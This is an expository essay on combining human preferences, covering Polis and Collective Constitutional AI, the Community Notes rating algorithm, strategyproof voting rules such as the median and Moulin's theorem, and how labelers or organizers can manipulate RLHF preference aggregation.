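In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model on a list of written principles, called a constitution, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 American adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers admitted only people who already knew something about generative AI.

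Moderators reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant suggestions. Polis found two groups, one almost twice the size of the other. The researchers then selected statements in order of consensus score, from the highest down to 0.723, until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's existing constitution. After they combined similar statements, they had 75 principles.

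They trained one model on these principles and another on Anthropic's standard ones, keeping everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which the public's principles mention explicitly. Human raters found the models about equally helpful and slightly preferred the standard model for harmlessness.

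The public model's answers to opinion-poll questions matched Americans' views slightly less well, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of the public's principles about impartiality. A model can therefore follow rules that people chose and still not share their opinions. However, the experiment didn't directly measure how well the model followed its rules, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied this for individual principles.

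*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. That isn't quite right between the two groups, because a product of two shares can't reach 0.723 unless both shares do, so every accepted statement had an estimated 72% support or more in each group. The objection does hold within a group. A statement opposed by a tenth of the participants, all in the larger group, would still have passed if everyone else had supported it.

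### Do the groups reflect the public or the software?

Governments and civic groups have since used Polis, or adaptations of it, in countries including Finland, Slovakia and the United Kingdom. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 conversations with at least 100 participants each. Polis reported two groups in 75% of the conversations for which the number of groups was available. Gelauff recalculated that number from the final votes in 112 conversations and got a different result in 42, usually a higher one.

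One reason is that Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, and each update starts from the previous result. The final groups therefore depend partly on the order of the votes, and Gelauff couldn't reproduce them from the published data. The recalculated groups aren't necessarily better. But as the example with P, Q and R shows, going from two groups to three can reverse the ranking of two statements.

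The groups also depend on which statements people see. Organizers wrote a median of 23 statements before opening a conversation. They rejected 45% of all the statements that participants submitted, although the rate in a typical conversation was much lower. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which votes vary most, so ten similar statements about directness have far more influence on the map than one about caution. In that case, R might not appear as a group.

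Small and colleagues reply that Polis gives participants more control over the agenda than an ordinary survey, because participants can add whatever the organizers left out. Gelauff recommends that organizers repeat the analysis themselves after voting closes. They could, for example, rank the statements using two, three, four and five groups and report those that rank high every time. They would need to compare rankings rather than raw scores, because each additional group multiplies the score by another number below one.

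Even a stable grouping can represent some people badly. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) points out that k-means may assign people to a group whose centre is far from their position. Gelauff also cites a 2024 randomized trial in which participants felt better represented by a summary based on voting theory than by one from Polis.

### How Community Notes discounts one-sided support

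Volunteers on X rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's main model predicts rater u's rating of note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

Without the last term, this is the recommender baseline described earlier, with offsets i_u for the rater and i_n for the note. The last term, f_u f_n, is a one-dimensional matrix factorization, and its dimension roughly follows the political left and right. The product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

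Community Notes uses this product to separate partisan support from general approval, rather than to match people with items they will like, and then judges the note by its offset. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the current rule requires an offset of at least 0.40 and a factor f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, along with other conditions.

To fit the model, X minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times each squared offset and 0.03 times each squared factor. Suppose a hundred people rate a note, and each would give an average note 0.4. Some are at 1 on the political dimension and the others at −1. If we keep the raters' own values fixed and scale the penalties as Laprevotte does, the results are:

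| Raters at 1 | Raters at −1 | Average rating | Note's offset | Note's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, all "helpful" | 10, all "helpful" | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 90, all "helpful" | 10, all "not helpful" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 100, all "helpful" | none | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Only the note in the top row qualifies. In the middle row, an offset of about 0.1 and a factor of about 0.5 fit the ratings almost perfectly, giving 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the supporters and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the opponents.

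In the bottom row, nobody from the other side has rated the note, so the ratings can't show whether its appeal is partisan. An offset of 0.6 and a factor of zero would fit the ratings just as well. But the penalty on offsets is five times as high, so the model attributes about five sixths of the support to politics.

### Few notes appear, and most appear late

The penalty also delays notes that people on both sides like. If a note's ratings exceed what the other terms predict by r on average, then after k ratings its offset is about

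r × k / (k + 9).

A note with an r of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and a note with an r of 0.45 needs 72. This prevents X from showing notes based on a few lucky ratings, but many good notes never get enough ratings to be shown. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met the main model's other conditions. A third of them would have qualified if they had kept receiving ratings like the ones they already had. Of those that were at least six months old, 44% had received no usable ratings after their first day.

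Overall, X shows about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Meta, which adopted a similar system in 2025, reported publishing 6%. Earlier studies cited by Laprevotte found that notes reduced the resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%, but usually appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had occurred.

In one study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, but that result covers only one topic. The algorithm measures whether people on both sides find a note helpful, so a false claim that both sides believe could qualify.

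Since late 2025, X has used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. Laprevotte instead proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong as that of several earlier published notes on eight measures, including support from each political side. In a test on 857,256 past notes, this rule selected 75% of the notes that X had published and added 35,945 others. Raters drawn from across X's contributors judged the additions about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had published. But for notes that both systems published, the rule was typically less than an hour faster.

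Writing more notes doesn't solve the shortage of ratings. X has allowed AI-written notes since July 2025. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing half of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. People still rate these notes, so more notes mean more work for the same raters.

### Coordinated ratings

A system that needs support from both sides gives each side some power to block. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes what may be a real case. A note gained helpful status within about three hours. The author of the disputed post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it lost that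 status. The timing suggests the campaign worked, but the note might have lost its status anyway.

X extended its detection of coordinated ratings in May 2025, according to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025). X says the system stops such ratings from helping a note gain helpful status. This addresses campaigns to publish a note, but not campaigns to remove one. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists other safeguards that could help against removal campaigns, including a model that predicts status changes and a waiting period in which provisionally helpful notes collect more ratings.

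### Minorities on a second dimension

In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested whether one dimension is enough. They fitted the Community Notes model to 55.7 million ratings with different numbers of dimensions and measured the typical error on ratings they had held back. The error was 0.377 with no dimensions, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second dimension therefore captures real disagreement, but the third adds almost nothing.

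Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second dimension as trust in institutions because notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine are furthest from its centre, but they didn't ask raters how much they trust institutions. The positions of active raters form two humps on the political dimension but a smooth gradient on the second, so dividing people into groups would suit political disagreement better.

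They also examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding a dimension wouldn't by itself get more of these notes published, because their offsets are low in both versions of the model, but it would show that people at one end of the second dimension found them helpful.

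A small minority on a missing dimension has the opposite problem, because its objections may not be enough to block a note. Suppose P is at −1, Q is at 1 and R is at 0, since R differs from the others in caution rather than directness. If everyone in P and Q finds a note helpful and everyone in R finds it unhelpful, the note's offset is 0.44 and it qualifies. When the ten objectors were at the opposite end of the political dimension, the offset was only 0.10. Polis would give R a veto if it recognized R as a group.

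According to X's documentation, X uses one dimension to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as the data grow. With two dimensions, X would have to decide whether a note needs agreement across both, which would block more notes, or across either, which would let more through. More dimensions wouldn't help groups that have too few raters. X published 7.8% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.9% of all notes, but the difference disappears after adjusting for the number of ratings the notes received.

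### Conflicts that drop out of the result

Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements they left out of the chatbot's constitution because the groups disagreed. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. The constitution takes neither side, but the chatbot still has to answer questions in which the two conflict. The researchers acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model, so its training determines how it handles them.

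Polis also tends to collect more votes on statements that people like, because it chooses the next statement at random but gives popular ones a higher chance. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported is 121 times as likely to appear as an otherwise equal one that everyone opposed. Gelauff discovered that a bug had switched off this weighting between March 2025 and July 2026, so comparing conversations from before and during that period could show how much it affects the results.

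However, Polis's reports also list the statements that divide the groups, and Huang and colleagues published their voting data. Decision-makers miss the conflict only when organizers give them just the points of agreement. Organizers could instead give them both lists, with the level of support in each group.

Community Notes gives ordinary readers less information. If raters are divided about a note, readers see the post with nothing beneath it, just as they would if nobody had questioned it. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which putting warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Researchers can still find the disputed notes, because X publishes the ratings and the code.

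## Whether people gain by exaggerating their preferences

We can call a way of combining preferences honest for two reasons. The published result may show where people disagree, as a Polis report does when it lists divisive statements. Or the rule may give participants no reason to misstate what they want, a property called strategyproofness. The median is strategyproof, but it doesn't show disagreement. On the caution scale, where ninety people want 2 and ten want 8, the median is 2, and nobody can move it closer to what they want by lying. But it would also be 2 if all hundred people wanted 2.

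When preferences are averaged, people can gain by exaggerating them. With truthful answers, the average caution is 2.6. If R's ten members report 10 instead of 8, the average rises to 2.8, closer to what they want, while the median stays at 2. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, quote Francis Galton's complaint that averaging gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness".

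### When everyone exaggerates

P and Q can exaggerate too, since they want less caution than 2.6. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, worked out what people report if they know one another's preferences and each gives the report that serves them best. Anyone who wants more than the final result reports the top of the scale, and anyone who wants less reports the bottom. Only people whose favourite is exactly the result may report something in between.

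In the example, R's members report 10, the other ninety report about 1.1 on average, and the result is exactly 2. R does worse than if everyone had told the truth. If R had thirty members, they would report 10, the other seventy would report 0, and the result would be 3. Renault and Trannoy show that a minority does better under averaging than under majority rule if its share of the votes exceeds the majority's choice, with both measured from 0 to 1. With ten members, R doesn't meet this condition, because its share is 0.1 and the majority's choice is 0.2.

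Strategic averaging doesn't always distort the result much. On the directness scale it gives 4.0, close to the truthful average of 4.1. In a later paper, Renault and Trannoy find that if the average taste is in the middle of the scale, the strategic result in a large group differs from that average by at most about a fifth of the scale's length, while the median could be anywhere on the scale.

Louis and colleagues show that discarding the highest and lowest reports before averaging still leaves people with a reason to report the ends of the scale, unless the trimming leaves only the median. In their laboratory experiment with groups of five, participants exaggerated under both the plain average and an average without the highest and lowest reports, though extreme participants did so slightly less after trimming. Participants were more sincere under the median. Trimming also moved results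 towards the median participant's favourite. In the running example, dropping the ten highest and ten lowest reports on caution would remove R altogether.

### Moulin's theorem

Preferences are single-peaked if each person has one favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The median is then strategyproof, meaning that no one can get a result they prefer by misreporting their favourite point. If a member of R reports any number above 2, the median stays at 2, and reporting a number below 2 could only lower it.

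Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that use only each person's favourite point, treat everyone alike, and never choose a result when another would be better for everyone. He proved that if nobody can gain by lying under such a rule, it must take the median of people's reports together with a smaller number of fixed ballots that the designer adds.

Fixed ballots let the designer decide how much a minority counts. With 99 fixed ballots at 4, the result for caution is 4 unless all hundred people want less than 4 or all want more. R gets a more acceptable result and still can't gain by exaggerating. But the designer has to justify choosing 4, and has to choose it before seeing the reports.

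A designer can also space the 99 ballots evenly, from 0.1 to 9.9. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) prove in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* that this spacing gives the only rule that is both strategyproof and proportional. For example, if ninety people want 0 and ten want 10, the result is 1. Renault and Trannoy's formula for strategic averaging gives exactly this median when votes are equal. The designer can therefore get the same result from truthful answers that averaging would produce from exaggerated ones. The truthful answers also describe people better, because they put R at 8 rather than 10.

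### More than one dimension

Moulin thought that extending his theorem to two dimensions would be difficult. The obvious approach takes the median separately on each scale, such as caution and directness. Nobody can gain by misreporting if the level of caution people prefer doesn't depend on how direct the answer is, and if the system can deliver every combination of the two. Someone who wants warnings only in blunt answers may have reason to misreport the level of caution they prefer once they can guess how direct the answers will be.

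The result also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose there are only three people, at P, Q and R. The median directness is 5 and the median caution 2, so the result is (5, 2). If we instead use the sum of the two scores and the difference between them as the axes, which amounts to a 45-degree rotation, the medians are 10 and 0, which is (5, 5) on the original axes. A continuous-latent model often leaves the rotation to the analyst, who can then manipulate the result by picking the axes after seeing the answers, even if no participant can manipulate it.

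### What the three descriptions reward

Under a typical-person model, people gain by exaggerating even when each person gets their own answer. If a member of R gives three answers that average 10 instead of 8, their estimate rises from 5.3 to 6.3. If all ten members do this and the noise stays the same, the estimated variation between people also rises, so the model shrinks each person's estimate less toward the average, and the estimate becomes 7.4. Developers can't easily detect exaggeration, because the answers look like those of someone who habitually ticks the ends of the scale.

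In a continuous-latent model, exaggeration can also change the dimensions. If R's members report 10, the single dimension fitted to all hundred people tilts towards caution, and the model's figure for R's caution rises from 2.8 to 4.1.

Extreme types are the easiest to move. If one member of R claims to want (5, 10), the third archetype moves to that point, because the other nine members are inside the larger triangle and still fit perfectly. The table shows how such claims affect three ways of choosing one answer for everyone.

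| False claims | Average | Median on each scale | Max-min over extreme types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4.1, 2.6) | (2, 2) | (5, 4.25) |
| One of R claims (5, 10) | (4.1, 2.62) | (2, 2) | (5, 5.4) |
| All ten of R claim (5, 10) | (4.1, 2.8) | (2, 2) | (5, 5.4) |
| Five of Q claim (10, 0) | (4.2, 2.5) | (2, 2) | (6.6, 3.4) |
| One each of P, Q and R claims (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 10) | (4.1, 2.58) | (2, 2) | (5, 3.75) |

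Under max-min, one liar in group R gains as much as ten liars would. When each of the three groups has one liar, those three people determine the result for everyone, and R ends up worse off than if everyone had been truthful.

Clusters are harder to move than archetypes, but a coordinated bloc can still move them. With three clusters, k-means groups the five members of Q who claim (10, 0) with the rest of Q, and that cluster's centre moves only to (8.3, 1.7). With four clusters, the five form their own cluster, and the max-min answer moves to (6.6, 3.4). This cuts the distance between Q and the answer from 3.75 to 2.0.

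These results come from a geometric example without noise. In real data, a single false report would usually move an archetype less, and robust fitting might discount it. Researchers have confirmed that people can game max-min rules, but have not yet confirmed this for learned archetypes or coordinated blocs.

### Attacks on chatbot training

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which labelers, the people who judge answers for training, divide 100% between two answers. One labeler's true opinion is 60–40, and everyone else's is 20–80. The rule for combining their reports takes the lowest figure each answer received, 20 and 40, and rescales them to total 100%, which gives 33–67. If the first labeler instead reports 87–13, the lowest figures are 20 and 13, and the result is 60–40, which matches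 that labeler's true opinion however many others disagree.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that labelers can also gain by misreporting their preferences under MaxMin-RLHF, the max-min training method described earlier. In their example, one labeler values only the first of two features, and the other gives both a weight of one half. A balanced answer has 0.5 units of each feature, and a one-sided answer has 0.75 units of the first and none of the second. The balanced answer is worth 0.5 to each labeler, while the one-sided answer is worth 0.75 to the first labeler but only 0.375 to the second. If both report truthfully, the rule therefore chooses the balanced answer. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature, the balanced answer seems to be worth nothing to them, so the rule chooses the one-sided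 answer.

Methods that add up everyone's rewards are vulnerable too. Suppose 99 labelers care mildly about accuracy, and one cares only about seeing a certain slogan. Answer A is accurate. Answer B is inaccurate, contains a trace of the slogan and is full of emoji, which nobody cares about. If the labeler who wants the slogan claims to love emoji as strongly as the system allows, that claim can outweigh the preferences of the other 99 and make B win. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a case of this form to show that one dishonest labeler can destroy almost all of the achievable benefit.

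Labelers can exaggerate in this way even if they only choose between two answers at a time. Someone who values one answer a point more than another normally picks it 73% of the time. If they pick it 98% of the time instead, the estimated difference is about four points.

### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labelers may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total benefit. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If people can have any preferences over three or more options, a strategyproof rule without lotteries must either follow one fixed person or ignore all but two options. A rule that follows one labeler must choose that labeler's favourite answer, even if it is worthless to everyone else and another answer is nearly as good for that labeler and excellent for the rest.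 Rules that use lotteries do no better in the worst case.

Moulin avoided this theorem by restricting preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead restrict what the system can do, by assuming it can set each feature of its behaviour independently within fixed limits. Their method estimates how much weight each labeler puts on each feature, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians compatible with the data. If the estimates were perfect, this would amount to a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature, and nobody could gain by lying. With n comparisons per labeler and d features, the possible gain is at most on the order of √(d/n), multiplied by a factor for how well the labeler's comparisons cover the system's possible behaviours. A hundred times as many comparisons would cut this limit to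 a tenth.

The loss of average benefit has a bound of the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out the factor for coverage. The left-hand term is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and according to the theorem it disappears as the number of labelers grows. But that is true only if the population's median and average coincide. The proof assumes merely that extreme weights are rare, which isn't enough. In the earlier example of university advice, mentioning the grant brings an average gain of 1.2 points, but the median is a loss of one. The median method would leave out the grant however many students it asked. It protects the majority from exaggeration by a small group, but also ignores that group when its strong preferences are genuine.

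### Lotteries and payments

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary pooled training can approach a strategyproof rule. The result assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the system faces the same questions in use as in training, and that it picks answers with the probabilities it has learned. On average, the system then affects each person as if it chose a labeler at random for every question and followed their choice. Labelers who always pick the answer they prefer can only make it less likely by lying, but those who normally pick it 73% of the time can still gain by picking it every time. The result also doesn't cover a chatbot that always gives the top-scoring answer.

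The loss from following random labelers can be unlimited when a few people feel strongly and a large majority leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. But some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data did worse than they would have if the system had chosen between answers at random.

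*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), which aims to give groups influence in proportion to their size, offers a weaker guarantee against misreporting. It shows that groups do best by naming their true first choice, and it limits what they can gain by misreporting their other preferences.

Park and colleagues would instead charge labelers for the harm their reports do to others, so that telling the truth is best for each labeler whatever anyone else reports. They suggest that governments could do this through taxes, or companies through pay. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies this kind of payment rule to dividing resources. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies repeated rounds and aims to give truthful workers more influence or payment over time. Kleine Buening and colleagues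 think payments are often impractical.

### Who has reason to manipulate

Many annotators have little reason to exaggerate. A hired rater who judges a few dozen unrelated answers for a fixed fee may never use the product and usually doesn't know how the developer will combine the ratings. If one rater in a thousand reports 10 instead of 8, the average moves by 0.002. Carelessness is probably a bigger problem in this setting, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labelers may also have strategic or ideological motives.

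This reply is weaker when participants will live with the result, as in a public consultation or a small committee that sets rules for allocating kidneys. It also fails for organized campaigns, such as the apparent one against a Community Note. A large population doesn't protect a max-min rule over extreme types either, since one person at the edge can still move a type. Another drawback of relying on ignorance is that developers would have to keep the aggregation rule secret from the people it affects.

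The organizer of the ratings may have the motive and the knowledge that annotators lack. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that an organizer can steer a model by choosing who judges what, even if everyone answers truthfully. The study used 104 people's recorded judgments of chatbot conversations. A simulated organizer knew how each person had judged 100 earlier conversations and assigned new ones to the people most likely to call them unsafe. Each person still judged three new conversations, and each conversation kept the same number of judges and the same gender mix.

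In one test, the resulting model flagged 72% of new conversations as unsafe, compared with 16% when assignments didn't depend on past judgments. The effect was much smaller in another test, where the figures were 5% and 0%. Liu and colleagues also tested a safeguard on ratings of road hazards. They made some of the assignments by a rule that doesn't depend on people's judgments, which narrowed the gap between models steered towards high and low ratings without reducing anyone's participation.
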